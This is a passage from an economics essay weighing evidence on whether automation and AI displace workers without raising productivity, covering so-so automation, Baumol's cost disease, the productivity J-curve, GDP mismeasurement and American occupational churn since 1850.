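To find out how common this is, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared detailed demographic groups in American data for 1980–2016. Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell furthest behind between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as expected if the best-paid jobs were disappearing. They also identified high-rent jobs as those with high pay for similar workers, large pay losses after layoffs, and low quit rates. Exposed groups moved out of such jobs faster than others. The jobs they lost to automation had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives.

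They estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the exposed groups accounts for 42 percentage points of this and lost rents for the other 10. Cost savings from automation would have raised TFP by 3% over the period, but the replacement of workers in high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of that, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%, or at most 0.04% a year.

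If these estimates are right, automation greatly changed who earned what but barely raised TFP. This is the best evidence for the view that disruption can come with little productivity gain. The evidence on wages is stronger than that on TFP, because the wage patterns appear directly in the data, whereas the TFP gain is calculated from the model. The model treats rents as fixed. If unions accept lower pay when robots threaten their members' jobs, firms have less reason to buy robots, and the economy wastes less. If the extra pay partly reflects skills that the data do not record, the true rents are below 35%.

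### Objections

But according to Restrepo's own review, automation that raises TFP also raises average wages in a competitive economy where firms can obtain as much capital as they want at a given price. Competition forces firms to pass their savings on, and since the price of capital does not change, the gain goes to workers. In the earlier example, a TFP gain of 0.25% would raise average wages by about 0.4%, even though 7.5% of workers had lost their tasks. The review cites an earlier estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation since 1980 raised American wages by 6% on average.

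On this account, so-so automation hurts only particular groups of workers, and only if they also find it hard to move into other work. The wider fall in labour demand lasts only until firms have invested and expanded enough to employ the displaced workers again. How long that takes is an empirical question and cannot be determined from the model. The result also depends on the absence of rents, so it would not hold in the economy that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe in 2025.

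Evidence on robots is mixed. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons 2018) contrasts two studies that used the same robot data in different ways. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages, with no measurable effect on total hours. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets and found that employment and wages fell in places more exposed to robots. According to Restrepo, Graetz and Michaels's employment estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large loss, while comparisons between places miss jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere.

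Investment data are a more serious problem for the view that so-so automation is happening on a very large scale. Machines that save only 5% cost almost as much as the workers they replace. In the example they cost 4.75% of GDP a year, so if capital's share of income is one third, the economy needs about 14% more capital, or about 1.4% a year over ten years. In the figures that Mishel and Bivens used, all American capital grew by only 1.7% a year between 2007 and 2016. Automation of this size would have accounted for about four fifths of that growth, which is hard to believe, since firms also had to build offices, replace old equipment with better models and equip new staff. Displacement at a fraction of that rate would fit the figures.

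### Why firms buy technology that saves little

*The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, an article by Brown from MIT's business school, lists four reasons Acemoglu gives that firms replace people for such small savings.

Some technology shifts work to customers. Shoppers scan and bag groceries at a self-checkout, and airline passengers work their way through telephone menus. Acemoglu notes that American airlines face little competition, so they can get away with poor service. Self-checkouts distort the productivity figures because statisticians count the cashier's hours but not the shopper's. Output per hour in the shop can therefore rise even if the total work of buying groceries does not fall.

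A firm may also automate for a very small gain because it does not bear the costs that displaced workers face. Other firms overestimate what machines can do. Tesla tried to fully automate its California car plant but ran into delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted that this had been a mistake. Some firms accept a poor return now because they expect to collect data, learn, and be ahead of their rivals in ten years. For them, so-so automation may be a stage in a technology's development. Acemoglu himself expects self-checkouts to become efficient once they can identify the contents of a trolley without each item being scanned.

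Acemoglu and Restrepo also blame the American tax system, which subsidises equipment and taxes employment. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and the employer pays another $8 in payroll tax. A machine that does the same work for $105 saves the firm $3, but it uses economic resources worth $5 more than the worker's wage.

These reasons explain why so-so automation might exist, but they do not show how common it is. The 2019 paper offers further reasons why productivity growth slowed while automation, by its estimates, sped up. Firms that concentrate on automation create fewer new tasks, and new tasks also raise productivity. These firms also run out of good opportunities to automate and turn to worse ones. And if wages grow slowly, replacing a worker saves less.

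### Baumol's cost disease

Productivity can grow slowly even when machines are excellent, if the workers they replace move into less productive work. Baumol argued in 1967 that this can happen when some industries improve faster than others. Factories produce more per worker every year, but there is a limit to how many people a carer can look after. If customers want both goods and care, and more of one cannot make up for less of the other, workers move from factories to care.

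Suppose 50 people work in factories and 50 in care, and each produces one unit a year. Output per factory worker grows by 4% a year, and output per carer does not grow. Households always want equal amounts of goods and care.

| | Start | After about 18 years | After about 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per factory worker | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Factory workers | 50 | 33 | 20 |
| Carers | 50 | 67 | 80 |
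| Total output (goods and care) | 100 | 133 | 160 |
| Growth in output per worker that year | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Workers leaving factories that year | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Growth equals 4% multiplied by the share of people who still work in factories, so it declines towards zero even though factory technology keeps improving at the same rate. TFP growth declines in the same way, since the example has no capital. Carers' pay has to keep up with factory pay, so care becomes four times as expensive relative to goods over the 35 years, an effect economists call "cost disease".

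In this example, factories shed 60% of their jobs while national productivity growth more than halves. But the share of the workforce leaving factories each year falls as growth slows, and it never exceeds the growth rate. Baumol's mechanism can therefore explain why growth is slow in an economy where technology is still displacing people, but it cannot by itself explain how displacement could be large and rising while productivity growth stays low.

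Growth in output per hour would be a worse guide to displacement if people moved into jobs that were already much less productive. In 2015, the Nobel-winning economist Michael Spence asked in Project Syndicate why productivity had grown slowly for at least 15 years in countries where many industries had the money and the will to automate. He argued that people who lose jobs in industries that compete internationally, such as manufacturing, move into domestic services where output per worker is lower.

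Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argues that displaced workers can also end up in jobs that cancel each other out. He imagines 100 farmers, 50 of whom are no longer needed because farming has become more productive. If those 50 build washing machines, the economy becomes much richer. If they become servants or artists, productivity growth fades, as Baumol predicted. If 25 become criminals and 25 become police officers, nobody is better off, although the police officers' pay counts towards GDP. Turner thinks a growing share of modern work is of this last kind, such as lawyers working against other lawyers.

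### Jobs and pay in 19 countries

Autor and Salomons used data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007 to test how productivity growth in one industry affects workers elsewhere. Employment grew about 0.95 percentage points a year more slowly in industries where TFP grew 1 point faster. But job losses in one industry are a poor guide to employment in the whole economy, so they also estimated the effects on its suppliers and customers, on total demand as incomes rise, and on the mix of industries.

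A fall in an industry's output can lower its measured total factor productivity (TFP), so cause and effect are hard to separate. They therefore replaced each industry's TFP growth with the average for the same industry in other countries. Measuring technology by patents instead gave similar results.

*Is automation labor-displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) finds that industries where TFP grew quickly lost jobs, but job gains in customer industries and from higher demand across the economy more than offset those losses. Labour's share of income also fell in the industries with fast TFP growth, and other industries did not offset that fall. This effect on labour's share was absent in the 1970s and grew later, largely because wages responded less to productivity. The paper does not explain why labour's share fell faster in the 2000s.

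These results are good evidence that past productivity growth did not reduce total employment, and that workers still received a smaller share of what they produced. But they are poor evidence about so-so automation, because the study uses TFP growth to measure technological progress, and a machine that replaces people without raising TFP hardly shows up in that measure. Higher productivity also created the extra demand that led to jobs elsewhere, and so-so automation does not raise productivity in this way.

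### How both measures can stay low

So-so automation keeps TFP growth low, and movement into less productive work keeps growth in output per hour low. If both happen, neither measure rises much. In the table, machines again take over tasks worth 5% of GDP from 7.5% of workers, and displaced workers lose 35% of their pay, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure.

| What happens to the displaced workers | Output per hour | TFP if machines save 5% | TFP if machines save 30% |
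|---|---|---|---|
| They find no other work | +8.1% | +0.25% | +1.5% |
| They find jobs where they add as much as they used to earn | +5.0% | +0.25% | +1.5% |
| They find jobs where they add less, because the old job paid 35% more | +3.7% | −1.0% | +0.2% |

In the last row, the displaced workers earned 5% of GDP before and now add only 3.7%. Machines that are 5% cheaper than the workers were cost 4.75% of GDP, which is more than the workers now add, so the economy loses overall. Machines that are 30% cheaper cost 3.5%, so nearly all of the benefit disappears. This matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that lost rents cancelled most of the gains from automation.

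If the change took ten years, 0.75% of workers would lose their jobs each year, annual growth in output per hour would be less than 0.4 percentage points higher, and TFP growth would be slightly lower or unchanged. Nobody could identify this in national statistics. But under the same assumptions, replacing 2% of workers a year would add about 1 point to annual growth in output per hour, which is more than the euro area's total growth over the latest year. Displacement on that scale would go unnoticed only if the new jobs added very little to output or something else held productivity down.

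### Did workers move into less productive industries?

The OECD divides growth in output per hour into two parts. The within-industry part comes from changes inside each industry, including the closure of weak firms. The between-industry part comes from hours shifting towards industries with higher or lower productivity. If displaced workers were crowding into less productive industries, the between-industry part should be negative. After 35 years in the Baumol example, factories add 2.0 points to growth and the movement of workers subtracts 1.2, measured at the original prices.

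The OECD's figures for 2023–24 do not show this pattern. Most productivity growth came from changes within industries. Shifts between industries made a small positive contribution in about three quarters of OECD countries. Their effect generally ranged from −1 to +1 percentage points, though it was about −2.3 points in Lithuania. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of total hours worked in trade, transport and accommodation, the group that includes shops and restaurants, fell by almost 0.6 percentage points, while the share in professional and digital services rose.

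British information and communication firms come closer to the pattern that Baumol and Spence describe. Their output per hour grew by 7.8% in 2023, but their share of hours fell enough to produce one of the OECD's largest negative between-industry effects for that industry. One year of data from one industry is weak evidence, especially since British productivity figures for telecoms depend heavily on the price index.

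The OECD's test leaves out health, education, public administration and real estate. This is a large gap, because Baumol's argument applies best to hospitals, care homes and schools, where many displaced workers might find jobs. Including these sectors would not fully solve the problem, because the output figures for public services are so unreliable. The test also misses people who move to a worse job in the same industry, such as a bank analyst who moves to the bank's call centre.

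The between-industry part also depends on which prices statisticians use. At current prices, it would be about zero in the Baumol example, because care has become so expensive that an hour of it is worth as much as an hour of factory work. The slowdown would instead appear as a smaller contribution from factories, which employ fewer people than before. So even if the between-industry effect has been small in recent years, decades of movement into services may still have lowered growth.

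Workers' movement between industries is nonetheless unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown, because TFP growth has also weakened within industries. Annual TFP growth in manufacturing and in finance was about 4.5 percentage points lower in 2023–24 than in 2000–07. Weak demand and high energy prices explain some of the decline in manufacturing, but workers leaving for other industries would not normally make the remaining factories less efficient.

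So-so automation happens inside industries, so the lack of movement between industries is not evidence against it. The sources of growth inside industries are more informative. If firms were replacing many workers with machines of similar cost, capital deepening should account for most of the growth in output per hour, and TFP for little. The OECD finds that TFP accounted for most of the growth in most industries in 2023–24, as it has for a long time. Capital deepening contributed relatively more in information and communication services, where firms have invested heavily in software and computing equipment.

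## The view that the gains are late or missing from the statistics

So-so automation and Baumol's cost disease are reasons technology might displace workers without ever making the economy much more productive. A more optimistic view is that the gains are real, but firms need decades to achieve them and the statistics understate productivity in the meantime. Some economists go further and think much of what people gain from digital technology never enters GDP.

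### Computers, electric motors and the need to redesign

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for about two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this "Solow paradox" fits a general pattern in which general-purpose technologies spread for a long time before growth speeds up.

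The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric lighting had been on sale since 1879, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, usually under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole system kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place, which saved some energy but changed little else.

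The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine for repairs while the rest kept running. But existing factories still worked, so their owners had little reason to tear them down. Engineers and workers also had to learn the new methods. David found that about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s was associated with the growth of electric motor capacity.

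Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, applies this history to AI in *The AI Moment?* (2026). She describes banks that use AI to review the documents in a loan application. This saves time and money, but the banks still handle loans in much the same way, so she compares it to changing the motor and leaving the factory floor as it was.

Solow's paradox ended for a while with the computer boom of the mid-1990s. Daly recalls that official data in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, but later revisions showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the early figures because they did not fit the surge in computer investment or what executives were telling him. A few years of slow growth in first estimates are therefore weak evidence that productivity is not accelerating.

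### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory or an office takes work, and most of that work produces nothing for sale. Chad Syverson gives an example in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. If a company pays employees to build an office building, the national accounts include the building as investment, which is part of output, but if it pays them to reorganise the company around AI, the accounts usually include only the cost.

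The new organisation is intangible capital, a lasting productive asset with no physical form. National accounts include some intangible capital, such as software and research, but leave out most training and new ways of organising work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson worked out how this omission distorts productivity figures while a new technology spreads.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. In the second year, 10 of them redesign the firm's processes instead, and this work is worth as much as the goods they would have made. In the third year they go back to making goods, and the new processes add 2 units to output.

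| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods (in the accounts) | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| New processes (not in the accounts) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Measured TFP (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 102 |
| True TFP (year 1 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured TFP falls by 10% in the second year because the accounts omit part of the firm's output. In the third year, measured TFP is 2% too high because the accounts omit part of the firm's capital. The extra 2 units are a return on the earlier investment, as they would be if the firm had bought a machine. On a graph, the error falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

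Output per hour, which the skeptics use to test for displacement, is also too low in the second year. In the third year it is correct, because each worker does produce 2% more. The only error in that year's accounts is that the gain is recorded as TFP growth when it came from capital deepening.

For a whole economy, the error in annual growth is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (investment growth − capital growth)

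where s is measured investment in the new technology as a share of output, and m is the amount of hidden investment that comes with each dollar of measured investment. Capital growth is the growth of the stock that firms have already built up. If there are several types of capital, one adds up the errors for all of them.

Suppose firms spend 2% of GDP on software, and each dollar comes with two dollars of training and reorganisation that is left out of the accounts. While the technology is new, software investment grows by 20% a year and the stock of software by 5%. Measured TFP growth is then too low by 2 × 2% × 15%, or 0.6 percentage points. Later, investment growth drops to 3% while the stock is still growing by 10%. Measured growth is now too high by 2 × 2% × 7%, or about 0.3 points. When investment and the stock grow at the same rate, the error in measured growth disappears, however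 much unmeasured investment there is.

Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is growing faster than the capital stock. Research and development is an example. In the 2018 version of the paper, each dollar of a firm's research capital added between $1.85 and $2.98 to its market value, which suggests that a lot of hidden investment comes with it. But firms have invested steadily in research for decades, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors expect this hidden investment to distort current TFP growth very little.

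### How large the hidden investment is

The size of m is estimated from stock market values. If investors value a company at $3 more for every extra dollar of software it owns, the method treats the other $2 as the value of hidden assets, such as trained staff, and the cost of putting the software to use. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use this approach in the published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimate that, after adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software, American TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

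That is a large correction, but it applies to the level of TFP, while the slowdown is in TFP growth. If the missing 15.9% had built up evenly since 1961, when the data in the 2018 version begin, correcting for it would add less than 0.3 percentage points to growth every year, in both the boom and the slowdown, and the slowdown would be just as large. The hidden investment explains the slowdown only to the extent that it lowered measured growth more after the mid-2000s than in 1995–2004, when firms were also reorganising around computers.

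Share prices are also an imperfect guide to hidden capital. A company may be worth far more than its recorded assets because it has little competition and can charge high prices, as in De Ridder's model, or because investors are too optimistic. The method would count some of that value as training and reorganisation, making the correction too large.

The 2018 version also examined whether AI alone could explain slow growth. American GDP growth had fallen from 2.72% a year in 2000–07 to 2.17% in 2010–17, a drop of 0.55 percentage points, or $107 billion in 2017. Companies were investing an estimated $26–39 billion a year in AI, so to explain the slowdown, each of those dollars would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. The authors thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

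Even for 2017, the calculation overstates the effect on growth. A steady $107 billion of hidden investment lowers the level of measured GDP, but it lowers measured growth only in the year it first appears. To hide 0.55 points of growth in each of seven years, hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year and reach around $750 billion, and AI investment in the 2010s was much too small for that.

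### The J-curve in five countries

If hidden investment caused the slowdown, it should be large in every country that slowed. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the stock-market method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States for 2006–20. They covered research, software and "organisational capital", which they estimated from companies' sales and administrative costs.

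| Hidden investment related to | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Growth too low by at most 0.4 points | Smaller still |
| Software | Too low by up to 1.4 points | Mostly below 0.4 in Germany and the UK, little effect in France and Japan |
| Organisational capital | Too low for most of the period | Up to 0.8 points in the UK, small elsewhere |
| All three | Too low by up to 1.6 points, in 2019 | Much smaller |

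The British figures for organisational capital come closest to a J-curve, because measured growth was too low at first and then too high after 2018. In the United States, the error had not reversed by 2020. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that American companies pay the large costs of developing new software, which European and Japanese companies then use. They also think that managers in continental Europe and Japan are more reluctant to pay for major reorganisation.

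These results count against the J-curve as a general explanation of the slowdown, because TFP growth also fell sharply in Germany and France, where the study finds little hidden investment. At most, the J-curve could explain a good part of the American slowdown, and Europe would need a different explanation. The timing also fits poorly, because American growth slowed around 2005 but the largest error is in 2019. Since the data start in 2006, they cannot show whether hidden investment was any smaller during the boom.

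The estimates are also rough. The researchers had no direct data on most companies' software, so they assumed that each company held the average share for its industry. Where the stock market seemed to value an asset at less than its cost, they replaced that country's result with the average for all five countries. They report reaching the same conclusions when they instead assumed no hidden investment in those cases.

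### Early evidence from firms that use AI

American factories provide some of the best evidence that the benefits of AI take time to appear. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used detailed Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They found that productivity fell significantly when plants began using AI in production, and that early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. The version that the Census Bureau published also reports that profitability fell.

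Factories that adopted AI had more half-finished goods on hand, bought more robots and shed workers. McElheran and her co-authors attribute the fall in productivity to real disruption from changing how a plant works, not just to measurement error. In the J-curve of Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, by contrast, some of the early fall is measurement error, because the firm is producing valuable assets that nobody records.

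The later gains are harder to interpret because they depend on which plants survived and kept using AI. If the plants that handled AI worst closed or dropped it, the remaining ones would look good even if the average plant gained little. The technology is also older than today's AI systems, and few plants relied on it. In a Census survey of about 28,500 plants, only 22.8% used any AI in 2021, and far fewer used it heavily (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

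Software development is a better place to look for the effects of current AI systems. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The business school MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

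One explanation is that writing code was never the main constraint. A team still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and find users. If so, firms may get more from AI once they reorganise those other steps, much as factories did with unit drive. Alternatively, much of the extra code may have little value, in which case no larger gain is coming. The slow growth in downloads fits both explanations, but the first would be more convincing if releases and downloads began to catch up over the next few years.

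The national accounts could miss some of these gains even if they are real. Statisticians value the software that firms write for their own use mainly by its production cost. If the same programmers write twice as much useful software for the same pay, recorded investment may hardly change. The benefit would show up in GDP only when the software helped the firm produce more of something it sells.

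For most companies, though, the simplest reason for a delay is that they have barely started using AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms do not use it very intensively or at all. These firms cannot be making large hidden investments in AI, so the J-curve does not explain any slow productivity growth among them.

### Gains that never enter GDP

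Late gains eventually appear in the statistics. The mismeasurement hypothesis is the stronger claim that GDP leaves out much of what digital technology produces, so productivity growth may have slowed much less than measured.

Free services are the most obvious gap in the statistics. GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay, so a free online map adds almost nothing directly, however useful it is. Brynjolfsson and co-authors have proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds the benefit to consumers. To estimate that benefit, they offer people money to give up a service for a while and see how much they demand. They found in 2019 that counting Facebook this way would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

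Statisticians can also miss improvements in quality. If a phone's price stays at $500 but the phone gets 20% better, it has become cheaper in real terms, and statisticians should record more output for the same spending. If they notice only half of the improvement, they record too little output. Bounfour and colleagues cite a related argument by Philippe Aghion and co-authors that new sellers tend to charge less than established firms, so official price indexes are too high and measured output is too low.

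Nobody seriously disputes that such errors exist, but statisticians have always missed some of the benefits of new products. Radio and television broadcasts, for example, were free for decades. If official statistics have understated growth by 1 percentage point a year both before and since 2005, true growth has slowed exactly as much as measured growth. The errors can explain the slowdown only if they increased by about as much as measured growth fell.

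### Whether the errors grew enough

Syverson tested this in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). Growth in American output per hour had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–15. Had it not fallen, GDP in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, so the mismeasurement hypothesis needs roughly that much missing output. He ran four tests:

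- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it did not slow more in those that produced or used more digital technology.
- The largest existing estimate of what consumers gain from internet-based technology was less than a third of the missing $3 trillion, and most estimates were far smaller.
- Industries that make or service digital technology are a small part of the economy. To account for even a modest share of the missing output, they would have had to grow several times as fast as the data show.
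- If firms were paying people to make things they then gave away, national income should exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened before the slowdown and came from high profits, not from wages.

Round numbers are enough to check the third test. An extra $3 trillion would have been about 17% of American GDP in 2015. If digital industries made up 8% of measured GDP, their true output would have had to equal 25% of it, about three times what the statistics recorded. An error that large is hard to believe, even for industries whose prices are difficult to measure.

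None of the tests is decisive alone. Consumer benefits are very hard to estimate, and a country can gain from digital technology in ways that its computer purchases do not reflect. But the tests have different weaknesses and all lead to the same conclusion, as does the Facebook estimate. Annual growth fell by 1.5 percentage points, so making up the difference would take between 14 and 30 new services as valuable as Facebook, assuming there were no comparable free services in the earlier period.

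David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined whether the errors had grown in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They found that price indexes for some computing equipment had become less accurate since 2004. But correcting them made the slowdown in output per hour slightly worse, because the United States was by then producing much less of this equipment.

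The effect of a measurement error on GDP growth is its size multiplied by the share of output it affects. If statisticians missed 10 percentage points of annual improvement in computers when domestic computer production was 2% of output, they missed 0.2 points of growth. If they later missed 15 points but the share had fallen to 1%, they missed 0.15 points. Mismeasuring an imported phone does not change GDP growth, because GDP adds what consumers buy and subtracts imports, so the error cancels out.

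Byrne and his co-authors also argue that many benefits of smartphones and social media do not belong in market productivity, because these benefits make people's free time more enjoyable or useful without making businesses better at turning work and capital into output. They judge that the benefits are large, but too small to make up for what people lost from slower growth in the market economy.

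Research by Aghion and co-authors also does not support the hypothesis, although people often cite it as evidence. They estimated that, between 1983 and 2013, American statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year because new producers were replacing old ones. But the missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so they concluded that it could not explain the slowdown.

France is an exception to this fairly consistent picture. A review by Ian Goldin and co-authors, which Bounfour and colleagues cite, found that mismeasurement had a particularly large effect on TFP growth there. For the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves accept that free goods and faulty price indexes probably cannot fully explain the slowdown, which is why they turned to hidden investment.

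### What late or missing gains would mean for jobs

If the gains from AI are late, a stable labour market today is weak evidence about the next ten or twenty years. Factories that had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor had not yet changed most people's work, so their employment records in 1905 would have been a poor guide to the 1920s. Current employment at a bank that uses AI only to check loan documents may likewise be a poor guide to its later employment.

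Job losses may also come before the productivity gains. In the American factories that adopted AI, workers lost their jobs while productivity fell. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that employment, output and revenue later grew more strongly at the adopters. The later jobs may not have gone to the workers who had lost theirs. Productivity figures from the early phase alone would have shown no sign of successful automation, even though workers were already losing their jobs.

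An older example is the British industrial revolution, when wages stagnated for about half a century while industry expanded and firms accumulated capital. Economic historians call this "Engels' pause". Workers can therefore wait decades for a share of the gains, even from technology that eventually makes a country much richer.

Hidden investment also weakens the argument that slow growth in output per hour rules out large-scale displacement, though mainly in the United States. If the accounts missed 1.6 points of American growth over the latest year, as in the highest estimate for 2019, output per hour grew by 3.7% instead of 2.1%, which makes it more plausible that machines replaced 2% of workers. Some of those workers' hours would have gone into training and reorganisation, so not all of them would be out of work. Hidden investment is probably small in the euro area, so the argument against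 displacement on that scale is still strong there.

Unmeasured consumer benefits, such as better maps and free video calls, can improve people's lives without any firm needing fewer workers. If most of the missing gains are of this kind, technology could be doing much more good than GDP shows while causing little disruption.

Free services can also replace paid work. Suppose 1,000 people write a simple will with a free chatbot instead of paying a solicitor £300. Together they save £300,000, but recorded output from legal work falls by the same amount and solicitors have fewer hours of work. If legal work is about as productive as the average job, output per hour across the economy stays about the same. The skeptics' test would miss this displacement because the work has left the market instead of moving to a more productive firm. Online encyclopedias and free classified advertisements took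 work from publishers and newspapers in a similar way. The estimates of consumer benefits suggest that such effects were too small to matter much for national productivity before 2015, but they could still be severe for a single occupation.

### Whether a lag can excuse any data

Almost any figures seem to fit the argument that the gains are delayed, which weakens it. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) observe that American TFP growth has stayed close to its historical average since late 2022 while AI investment has surged, and call this consistent with the early phase of a J-curve. In their model, measured TFP falls while firms adopt a new technology and rises afterwards. Average growth, a fall and a rise could therefore all count as support. One would also expect average growth if AI had not yet affected productivity.

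Syverson acknowledges this difficulty in his 2026 paper. For earlier technologies, he writes, the period of understated productivity could last well over a decade, so even persistently slow growth would not show that AI is having no effect. That is correct, but then slow growth cannot be evidence for the J-curve either, and supporters need some other reason to believe in it.

The argument for a delay also leaves the starting date open. Electricity took almost 100 years to raise productivity growth if one counts from Michael Faraday's experiments, about 40 from the first commercial lighting and about 20 from the first use of unit drive. David's *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* describes computers as having evolved over forty years, whereas Solow's complaint came roughly two decades into the computer age. Daly dates the origins of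 AI to the 1940s and 1950s, which would make a large gain due about now. Allowing 40 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put that gain in the 2060s.

History is also a biased guide, because economists tend to study the technologies that succeeded. Electricity and computers brought fast growth after long delays, but many other inventions never had much effect, even after a long delay.

Still, some implications of the J-curve can be tested. Hidden investment has to keep growing faster than the capital stock, which it can do only for so long. In the earlier example, firms spent 2% of GDP on software and another 4% on training and reorganisation. If both kept growing by 20% a year in an economy growing by 2%, they would take up about 30% of GDP after ten years. Spending on that scale would show up clearly in payrolls and in surveys of how employees spend their time. If such surveys found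 little training or reorganisation, hidden investment could not be the reason for slow growth.

The J-curve also predicts that measured TFP growth will rise once the AI investment boom ends. If investment levelled off and measured TFP growth then stayed low for five to ten years, without a recession or another large shock to explain it, that would be strong evidence against the J-curve. Early adopters should also overtake similar firms that did not adopt, even when researchers include the adopters that closed. The United States should later have a larger measured boost than Germany or Japan, since it appears to have made the largest hidden investment.

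Tests of whether the gains are merely late are convincing only if people commit to a date and a number beforehand. Brynjolfsson did this in a $400 bet with Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. If he loses, it will be harder to argue that the gains from AI only needed a few more years. A win would be weaker evidence about AI, because growth could pass 1.8% for other reasons.

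## How much disruption the labour market shows

Economists who disagree about slow productivity growth also disagree about how much disruption there has been. ITIF thinks the labour market has been unusually calm, while Acemoglu and Restrepo find that many workers have lost well-paid jobs to automation. Censuses, payrolls and tax records show how jobs have changed, and they provide a check on these claims that doesn't rely on productivity figures.

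### How to measure occupational churn

Occupational churn is the rate at which the mix of occupations in an economy changes. To calculate it, one finds the change in each occupation's share of total employment over a period, ignores whether it is a rise or a fall, and adds up the results:

churn = sum over all occupations of |share at end − share at start|

| Occupation | Share at start (%) | Share at end (%) | Absolute change (points) |
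|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Factory workers | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Office workers | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 24 |

Churn in this example is 24 percentage points. Each job that shifts counts twice, once where an occupation shrinks and once where another grows, so 12% of jobs shifted. The share of people who changed occupation could be smaller, because farm workers may have retired while young people started in offices.

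Churn includes changes unrelated to technology. For example, American schools hired 600,000 more secondary teachers in the 1960s because the baby boomers had reached high school. Churn also misses some displacement. It does not rise if software replaces a bookkeeper who then finds a bookkeeping job elsewhere, or if an accountant's work changes completely but the job title stays the same.

### The American record since 1850

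Robert Atkinson and John Wu compiled the longest American series, from 1850 to 2015, in ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017). *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) starts in 1880 and uses 20 broad groups of occupations.

Atkinson and Wu compare each occupation's growth with the growth of total employment, add up the gaps, and divide by the number of jobs at the start of the decade. The result is the formula above multiplied by one plus employment growth. If total employment in the example grew by 25%, their churn rate would be 30% instead of 24%. Their method makes decades of fast job growth look more disruptive. They find churn of 60% in the 1850s, but they also say the labour force grew by more than 40% a decade in that era, so the change in shares was about 43 points or less.

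The table shows their figures for two lists of occupations, one from 1950 and a more detailed one from 2010. The figure for the 1950s comes from Quartz, which reported it as the highest of the 20th century.

| Period | ITIF, 1950 list | ITIF, 2010 list | Deming and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 60% | – | – |
| 1880–1900 (two decades) | 22% | – | Above any decade of the digital era |
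| 1950s | 37% | – | Part of the most volatile period, 1940–70 |
| 1960s | Above 25% | 46% | Part of the most volatile period, 1940–70 |
| 1970s | Above 25% | Below 46% | Calmer than 1940–70 |
| 1980s | About 20% | – | Calmer than 1940–70 |
| 1990s | About 20% | – | Among the calmest |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% | Nearly as calm as the 1990s |
| 2010–15 (five years) | 6% | 10% | 2010–19 among the calmest |
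| 2010–22 (twelve years) | – | – | Highest since the 1970s |

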